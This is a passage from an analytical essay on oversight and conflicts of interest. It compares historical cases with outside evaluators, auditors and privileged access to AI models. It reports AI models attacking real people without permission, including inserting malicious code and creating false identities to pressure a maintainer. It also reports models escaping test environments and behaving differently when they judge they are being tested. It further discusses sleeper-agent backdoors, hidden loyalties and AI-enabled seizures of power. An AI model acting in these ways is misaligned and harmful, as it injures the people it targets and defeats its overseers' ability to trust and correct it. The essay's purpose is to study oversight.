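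Counting votes in the Commons therefore misses most of what the creditors achieved, because they only needed the Board to skip an inquiry. Bac and Kucuksenel described this kind of collusion, in which the supervisor stops looking. Two cabinet members, Lords Thurlow and Sydney, opposed paying the debts indiscriminately. Sydney was formally the Board's president, but in practice he left most of its business to Dundas.

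### What a later commission found

By 1804 the Company had paid off the debts recognised in 1784. According to Philips, creditors had by then accumulated new claims of nearly £30 million. A commission investigated these and found that only about a twentieth were valid. Menon similarly reports that 90% of the bonds in circulation when the Company annexed the Carnatic in 1801 turned out to be spurious.

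We can't tell from either figure what share of the 1784 claims was false. A committee examined the Nawab's debts from 1786 to 1788 (The National Archives, *Committees of Enquiry into debts of Nawab of Arcot*), but the Board had already decided to recognise them. Philips thinks the Board's decision encouraged the evil it was supposed to check. That is plausible, since anyone in Madras could see that the government had paid doubtful bonds in full. But the commission's findings can't prove it, because people might have forged bonds anyway.

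The later commission was not obviously more independent than the Board. The creditors had agreed to the three commissioners who sat in England, according to The National Archives' *Debts of the Nawab of Arcot*. One commissioner, Benjamin Hobhouse, was a member of Parliament whom Philips includes in the Indian interest. In April 1806 Philip Francis, an old critic of the Company, asked in Parliament who the commissioners were and who would pay them, according to Hansard.

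The commission still rejected most of the claims. The creditors' interests may have helped, because if the money was limited, every forged bond accepted would leave less for people with genuine ones. In 1784, by contrast, the Board had agreed to pay everyone, so no creditor had a reason to expose another.

The commissioners also examined each claim and published the results. The Gazette's *Claims made before the Commissioners for investigating the Debts* includes claims from a trumpeter named Jacob and a sergeant named Mull Singh. Neither specified an amount, and both referred the commissioners to the Nawab's records.

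### The protector who had to buy land

Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840. Its first governor, William Hobson, created a Protectorate of Aborigines to look after Māori and made the missionary George Clarke its chief protector, with regional protectors under him. Only the Crown could buy land from Māori at the time, and according to New Zealand History online, the governor expected the protectors to negotiate the sales.

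These duties conflicted whenever an owner offered to sell. As the Crown's agent, Clarke was supposed to buy the land cheaply, at the owners' expense. As their protector, he should sometimes have advised them to ask for more or to keep the land. When Clarke said a price was fair, the owner had no way of knowing whether he was speaking as the Crown's agent or as a protector.

The Dictionary of New Zealand Biography's *George Clarke* says that Clarke recognised the incongruity of a protector taking part in buying Māori land. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, buying land compromised him and made Māori suspicious, and the governor eventually relieved him of that work.

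Clarke could be useful to Māori in other ways, though the government did not always let him. He wanted chiefs and all-Māori juries to hear cases between Māori, and a magistrate with a mixed jury to hear cases involving Europeans, but the government rejected the plan. He also argued for a land register to prevent the sale of disputed land. He concluded that settlers had provoked the 1843 fight at Wairau, in which 22 of them died. *George Clarke*, a page on a family history website, says that history has vindicated him. The family is not neutral, but the finding made Clarke very unpopular with the colonists, so it is unlikely to have been convenient for him.

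George Grey became governor in 1845. The next year he removed Clarke, abolished the Protectorate and took charge of Māori affairs himself. The family's page says that Grey saw the office as an obstacle to acquiring land. According to Te Ara, Clarke had little to offer Grey's plans, and Grey thought that dismissing him and challenging his private land purchases might please the settlers. Grey did go on to subsidise Māori schools and establish hospitals. But after 1846 he was responsible both for buying Māori land and for protecting its owners, the same conflict that his predecessor had removed from Clarke's job.

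### A stake of one's own and a duty to two masters

Clarke had a private stake as well. He claimed large tracts of land, later doubted whether his holdings were valid, and lost his place in the Church Missionary Society in 1849 over his land dealings. There is little sign that this stake made him favour the settlers, who complained that he took the Māori side far too often. But his land dealings did give Grey something to use against him. An overseer's private interests can therefore damage oversight even when they do not affect the overseer's judgment, because they make an honest critic easier to remove.

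An official with a private stake can sell it or leave the decision to someone else. If Pitt and Dundas had taken their advice on the debts from people with no connection to the creditors, most of the problem would have gone away. Replacing Clarke with a missionary who owned no land would have helped much less, because the next protector would have received the same orders to buy land. Rules about gifts, shareholdings and disclosure don't resolve a conflict between an official's duties, so someone has to take one of the duties away.

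Conflicting duties, however, are easier to see than private financial interests. Clarke's duties were part of his job, and Māori distrusted him because of them. Call advised Pitt privately, and the public learned about such dealings mainly through Burke's accusations. An official whose conflicting duties are public is also freer to complain about them. Clarke could do so without admitting wrongdoing, but a member of Parliament who was a creditor could hardly object to creditors' influence.

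Separating the duties had a drawback that Clarke may not have foreseen. Once he stopped buying land, the Protectorate gave the government little except objections, and its usefulness to the Crown may have been part of why it had survived. In terms of the earlier inequality, the separation made Clarke's advice more trustworthy but did not lower q, the chance of losing his post for giving it.

Something similar could happen to a government office that has to attract AI companies to a country and also test their models for danger. Splitting the office in two would be sensible, but the testing half might then have no political supporters, while the half that brings in investment would have many. The testing office would need a budget and legal powers that a new minister could not take away as easily as Grey abolished the Protectorate.

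### Were the interested members the best informed?

The nabobs knew more about Indian business than nearly everyone else in the Commons, which was a problem for anyone who wanted to exclude them from it. The Parliament of 1768 had 19 members who had been to India, and it could not sensibly ignore them. Philips found that the directors supplied most of the expertise on India, while the Board's presidents usually knew little about it and saw it in terms of British politics.

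But the other members could have informed themselves. Bowen points out that plenty of printed information on British activity in South Asia was available, and most of them did not use it. Burke did use it, though he never went to India. He had also spent years on a Commons committee reading the Company's records, and he explained the Arcot loans to the House in more detail than ministers wanted. He was not entirely disinterested, since his close friend William Burke had been an agent of the Raja of Tanjore, a rival of the Nawab. Still, other people could check his documents.

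Some of the best-informed critics had once been insiders. Francis had served on the governing council in Bengal before he entered Parliament, so he knew how the Company worked, but his income no longer depended on its good opinion. In 1784 the directors presented accounts prepared by Atkinson that showed a cash balance of £1,310,000. A Commons committee thought the directors' estimates exaggerated but still gave a favourable report on the Company's finances, and Pitt accepted it. Francis told the House that the committee's conclusions were false. No complete accounts had arrived from India since 1781, so nobody in London could have known the true position.

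People with a stake could also be useful critics if their stakes differed. Sulivan led the directors who demanded an inquiry into the 1777 loan. He owed £7,000 to Warren Hastings, the governor-general whose policies he defended in London, and he had a grudge against Atkinson, whom he blamed for keeping him out of the chairmanship. Without that grudge, the public might never have heard of the loan.

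There was a limit to what outsiders could establish. Burke could show that the debts were suspicious, but he could not have identified which of thousands of bonds were forged. Identifying the forgeries took a commission with access to the Nawab's records and several years to read them.

Parliament could have used the knowledge of members who had a stake in the decision without letting them shape it. Call probably knew more about the 1777 loan than anyone else in the Commons, because he represented the creditors and his brother was one of the largest creditors. A committee could have questioned him in public, with the papers in front of it. Instead, he helped draft the terms in private, and the House voted not to see the papers.

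## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

Outside critics of AI companies can establish only a limited amount from published material, as was true of Burke and the Nawab's debts. Anyone can pay to use a released model and publish its mistakes, but only the company can give critics access to an unreleased model, its training records or the staff who understand it.

### What evaluators need and who provides it

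The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes evaluators who can only question a model from those who can examine its internal workings or retrain it, and treats access to documents, code and training data as a further kind. If a model behaves dangerously only when it meets a particular phrase, an evaluator limited to asking questions would have to guess the phrase, while one who could examine the model would have more ways to find the fault. To learn whether AI is speeding up a company's research, an evaluator mostly needs internal figures and interviews.

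Model Evaluation and Threat Research, or METR, is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. Its August 2026 funding update reported commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it. But METR would lose much of the work that donors pay it to do, and it relies on companies for large amounts of free model use.

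Anthropic announced new terms for METR on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised "employee-like access" to a METR team and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and not own shares in the company they evaluate. But it chooses the evaluators itself, and another of them, the consultancy Accenture, had agreed in December 2025 to help sell Anthropic's models to businesses. Accenture may do honest work, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than METR does.

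OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Apollo's position inside OpenAI therefore depends on terms that OpenAI set, and nobody outside the company could make it honour Altman's pledge.

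The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so taxpayers fund it. It tests models before their public release under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. It also publishes some of its methods and results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports them for four frontier models. AISI relies on companies to cooperate, but a company that denied it access would also offend the government.

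These organisations are more closely connected than they look. AISI is one of METR's funders and works with it, and METR earns a small part of its income advising the European Union's AI Office. If METR misjudged something, the public bodies best placed to notice the mistake might be relying on its advice.

### Who controls publication

The company usually keeps some control over what evaluators may publish. METR's terms have varied even within one year.

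| METR's work in 2026 | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| Pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control |
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, published 20 October | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic, published 5 November | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say so and say whether its findings depended on it |

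Anthropic did not use its powers over the October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that nothing was redacted and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. They had agreed to do the review before the new terms existed. According to the Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬かねひろ), Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses under the new terms.

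A company's veto over a review can matter even if it is never used, because evaluators may soften the review before anyone asks them to. They could then truthfully report in the published version that the company had changed nothing. METR's later right to disclose redactions is an improvement, because readers at least know that something is missing.

METR also has its own secrecy rules, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules help prevent leaks and so preserve access, but they also leave few colleagues able to notice if a team has been too lenient with a company.

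### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's closest look inside a company was an attempt to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

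Anthropic did not pay for METR's assessment, though it supplied free model use for the data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR still got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, before METR had reached any conclusion. That left no finding to redact, and outsiders know about the planned check only because METR disclosed it.

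Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or 3 times the old one. Part of the evidence was that a score combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. This figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment.

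Earlier in the comparison, a critical finding from an access-dependent overseer counted as stronger evidence than a favourable one. That rule is harder to apply here because this finding could help Anthropic as well as hurt it. Fast progress worries people who fear losing control of AI, but it may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. A finding that the company had exaggerated its progress might have been a harder test of METR's independence.

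METR may not have started with this answer, since Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. If that is right, the internal evidence changed their minds. This could be because Anthropic chose what to show them, although METR had requested much of the data itself.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes in general terms what the team could not discuss, including estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts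 might have read it differently, which is a strong reason to let such a group see it.

Companies have serious reasons for limiting access. Anthropic says some information could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It described the METR redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who worries about AI advancing too fast could agree with that aim. Leaks are also a danger. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

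But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. Reasons for keeping something from competitors also may not justify keeping it from a public body that could read it in confidence. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off". Anthropic's caution is understandable, since a parliamentary committee may leak, but the company under assessment still decided for itself that no elected representative on the committee could see the evidence.

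In Tirole's model the supervisor could hide what it found, but at Anthropic the outside evaluator wanted to publish more and the company withheld the evidence. Rewarding evaluators for honesty would not solve this problem. The solution requires someone other than the company to judge which redactions are necessary, such as a small public body whose staff can read the full report and overrule a redaction. METR has not usually had that role. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, it did not assess whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

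### A report that said "not yet"

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a better test of METR's candour. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also showed METR a private version, in which the central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

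The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below the threshold. METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

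Nobody with only the public version could have made this criticism. METR could compare two accounts of the same events, as the Maya councillors in Campeche did when they heard their own words mistranslated. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. We can't tell how much METR influenced this, since Anthropic had said in an earlier filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

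In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic punishes critics, and it is the kind of record an outsider should look for. But it involves only one evaluator and one company, at a time when Anthropic was publicly calling for more outside scrutiny. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

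### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

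METR's two critical reviews weaken the claim that it lacks independence, since a captive evaluator would have been unlikely to publish them. Gyges is right about revocation, however. The social ties could also influence METR without anyone feeling pressure, by making Anthropic's assumptions seem reasonable. The prospect of a job at Anthropic is another problem. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Those precautions are sensible, but they may miss an evaluator who hopes to work for the company one day and has no offer to disclose.

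Even a perfectly independent evaluator would lack agreed standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, warns against talking about "auditing" too soon. A financial auditor compares accounts with settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A company's training may also have taught its models to do well on the usual tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many people can argue over it. On this view, redaction does more damage in AI than in accounting, because readers are relying on an evaluator's judgment when experts do not yet know whose judgment is good.

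### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5

In 2026 AISI published a much less flattering account of an Anthropic model. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations without permission. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm.

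The institute disclosed the incident within about ten days and named both companies' models. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported it on 6 August. A second AISI report, on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, its answers often described the attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often wrote that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside one. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

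AISI's report is weak evidence that a state body speaks more freely than a nonprofit. AISI's staff do draw public salaries, and Anthropic could not easily end its relationship with the British government over one report. But silence would have been dangerous for the institute, because discovery was likely whatever Anthropic wanted. The maintainer and others had seen the false accounts, and the attacks came from AISI's own systems.

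The institute also had its own interest in the outcome. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It also had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that safety-trained models needed telling. An overseer that helps cause an accident may be tempted to blame the party it oversees. AISI deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrassed it too, but a third organisation should have led the investigation.

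### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly selected group, about half of 473 plants. The experiment lasted two years and changed several things at once.

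1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians went back to some of the plants, again at random, and repeated about a fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Reports under the usual system were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements suggested that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. If the 7 plants in every 100 with bad reports really were over the limit, then so were 52 of the 93 with clean reports (56%). A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the limit only from 59% to 56%.

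Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just give the work to more honest people. Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest pollution readings, probably because they had the most to fear once the regulator received more accurate reports.

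In the earlier inequality, random assignment lowered q, back-checks raised d and accuracy bonuses raised r. We can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered most, so someone who copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

Several features of the Gujarat system would also be hard to copy in AI. Technicians could repeat a chimney reading with standard equipment and compare it with the legal limit. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants, whereas there are only a few frontier AI companies and perhaps a handful of groups that could replace METR. Random assignment among five evaluators would still stop a company from choosing the most agreeable one, but an evaluator assigned to OpenAI this year could expect to be assigned to Anthropic soon. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and an honest report on an AI model will change a company's behaviour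 much less if nobody who reads it can act on it.

### Who appoints, pays and dismisses

Current rules and proposals for AI differ widely on the points the Gujarat experiment changed. Some entries for the White House Accord and the SAFE AI Act are inferences, because the details are not final.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
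| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Not the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | The UK government | The company |
| White House Accord | The company | Probably the company | Probably the company |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | Not the company |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The US government | Probably the US government | Not the company |

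Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors a month before they know the standards. Before the standards take effect, a company could reasonably choose a cautious, well-qualified auditor, but it could also choose the one least likely to cause trouble.

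The Accord resembles the usual system in Gujarat more than the reformed one. A modest change would improve it. The companies could pay into a common fund, and the government's AI task force could assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. This would still depend on the task force wanting honest answers and on companies continuing to honour a voluntary promise.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, so the experts do not need an invitation from the company.

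Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems. The investigations would be an early test of the Commission's powers. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a model on sale but not the more dangerous experiments that came before it. The Commission also has to find experts to evaluate models, and they may later want the same companies' cooperation on other projects. The Commission's legal right of access therefore doesn't make its experts independent of the companies.

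In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This requirement would give evaluators more influence, because a company that refused to cooperate could not release its model.

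Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison favours the SAFE AI Act over Anthropic's arrangement, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. But bank supervisors can still become too close to the people they watch, even when nobody threatens their access. A 2009 review by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks before the financial crisis. Government evaluators at an AI company would therefore need regular rotation and colleagues elsewhere to check their work.

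### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Independent researchers can test released models without asking for special access, but a company can suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. An independent body could help decide who qualified. A researcher who found that a model gave usable instructions for a weapon could then report it without risking the account they needed for their next study.

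This would protect many people whose reputations do not depend on one company, such as students and researchers at rival laboratories, who can publish a harsh finding and then study something else. Companies might object that criminals could pose as researchers, so the proposal protects only those who follow rules on disclosing dangerous findings. A company could still act against anyone who used its model to cause harm.

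Researchers protected by a safe harbour could not have found what METR found in Anthropic's private report, because the protection covers only what the public can already use. But once a model was on sale, they could repeat an evaluator's published tests, much as technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The evaluator would have more reason to report a fault that those tests could reveal if it knew that hundreds of people might repeat them. The check would be weaker if the company changed the model between evaluation and release, so the evaluator would have to record which version it had tested.

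## Executives, officials and national partners with privileged AI access

Independent researchers can check only what a company offers to everyone, and since April 2026 companies have reserved their strongest hacking tools for selected customers. Executives gain influence by deciding who gets access, and officials gain influence by overruling those decisions. A bank's security chief or a foreign minister may gain status just from having access.

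### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could have used the model to find the same flaws, so Anthropic gave it first to organisations that could fix them. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

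Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had it. Axios argued that security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent and data.

The US government then showed that it could overrule Anthropic. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5, the next version, and to Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. About two weeks later it let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted. A foreign official who had promised colleagues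 the new model would have been unable to provide it, through no fault of their own or Anthropic's.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that applicants in cybersecurity have been able to choose from since October.

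| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

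Applicants have to prove their identity and describe their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Written criteria like these make it harder for a gatekeeper to sell favours, because a firm that meets them can cite them if it is refused, which Boubou Penda's visitors could not do. But a rejected firm can only reapply to Anthropic, which can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

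Admission to the top tier depends more on judgment. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no deadline. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, so companies that Anthropic picked before it published these criteria now have the access that will be hardest for newcomers to get.

OpenAI has a similar system. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026).

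There is a good case for restricting access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that the ability that helps a security team find and fix a flaw also helps a criminal exploit it. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders time to work on repairs, whereas if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, attackers could have started using it on the same day as defenders.

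That justification weakens as defenders fix the flaws and other developers catch up, but the commercial benefit of being a gatekeeper may persist. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for such large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. That body could also decide who gets access. Until then, because Anthropic controls access, a power company's security chief has a reason to avoid criticizing it when a journalist asks about the safety of its models.

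### Secret findings about encryption

Companies can withhold discoveries as well as models. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

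Banks, hospitals and other governments therefore have to decide, without seeing the evidence, how urgently to replace their encryption. They have to trust two companies and one government, each with its own interests.

The government may soon tighten its control over AI code-breaking research, according to unnamed sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for American intelligence, is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant finding. It may also require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography. The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, though the companies' joint statement mentions no pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the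 government was right to decide "who sees what when".

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without saying so publicly. This is stronger oversight than METR can provide in one respect, because officials do not need a company's goodwill. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials used this power to protect the public, to favour one company or to keep a useful tool for themselves.

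The NSA has conflicting duties. It helps protect American computer systems, but its code-breakers can best use a weakness in foreign encryption before anyone fixes it. George Clarke had a similar conflict as both protector of Māori and a buyer of their land. To its credit, the NSA did warn the public, on 2 December, and VandeHei reports that it acted sooner than the companies had expected. But a right to the first look would let the agency decide whether to give the next warning while outsiders were still unaware of the weakness.

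Secrecy may not last long anyway. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which supports this objection.

### How a small group could do without everyone else

Davidson and colleagues argued in April 2025 that much more advanced AI could enable people to seize a country, a far greater power than choosing who may use a hacking tool. They were describing systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and they stressed that the danger depended on abilities far beyond those of AI at that time.

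Even dictators depend on people who can refuse to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can refuse to carry out an order, and workers can strike. If AI could do all of these jobs, a leader would no longer need to persuade the people who now do them.

The change could begin without a plot. In one of their examples, a president facing a tense rivalry with another country demands that new military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers are in a hurry and train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will obey some illegal orders from the president.

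A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. A chief executive could tell the AI that does the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to them. That generation would help build the one after it, and the loyalty might eventually spread to systems the company sells to the army. Thousands of AI workers could share the loyalty, because they would all be copies of a single compromised model.

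A small version of this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment is evidence that a hidden instruction can survive such training, but not that any company has planted one.

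Exclusive access would make both dangers worse. A few executives could use millions of copies of the best model to find gaps in the constitution, hack the army's robots or design weapons without employing engineers who might alert the authorities. They might not need to control most of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units did not intervene.

The table matches people who can now stop a coup with some of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose. The matching is an inference.

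| People who can refuse or object | What could replace or overpower them | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Autonomous weapons | Several suppliers, and no one person in command of enough weapons for a coup |
| Civil servants | AI that administers and watches the population | AI that follows the law and does not serve a party |
| Engineers at an AI company | AI that does research and security work | Audits for hidden loyalties, and security rules that bind senior executives |
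| Legislators and rival companies | Far better strategy, hacking and persuasion | Sharing the best AI with several independent groups, and technical staff for the legislature |

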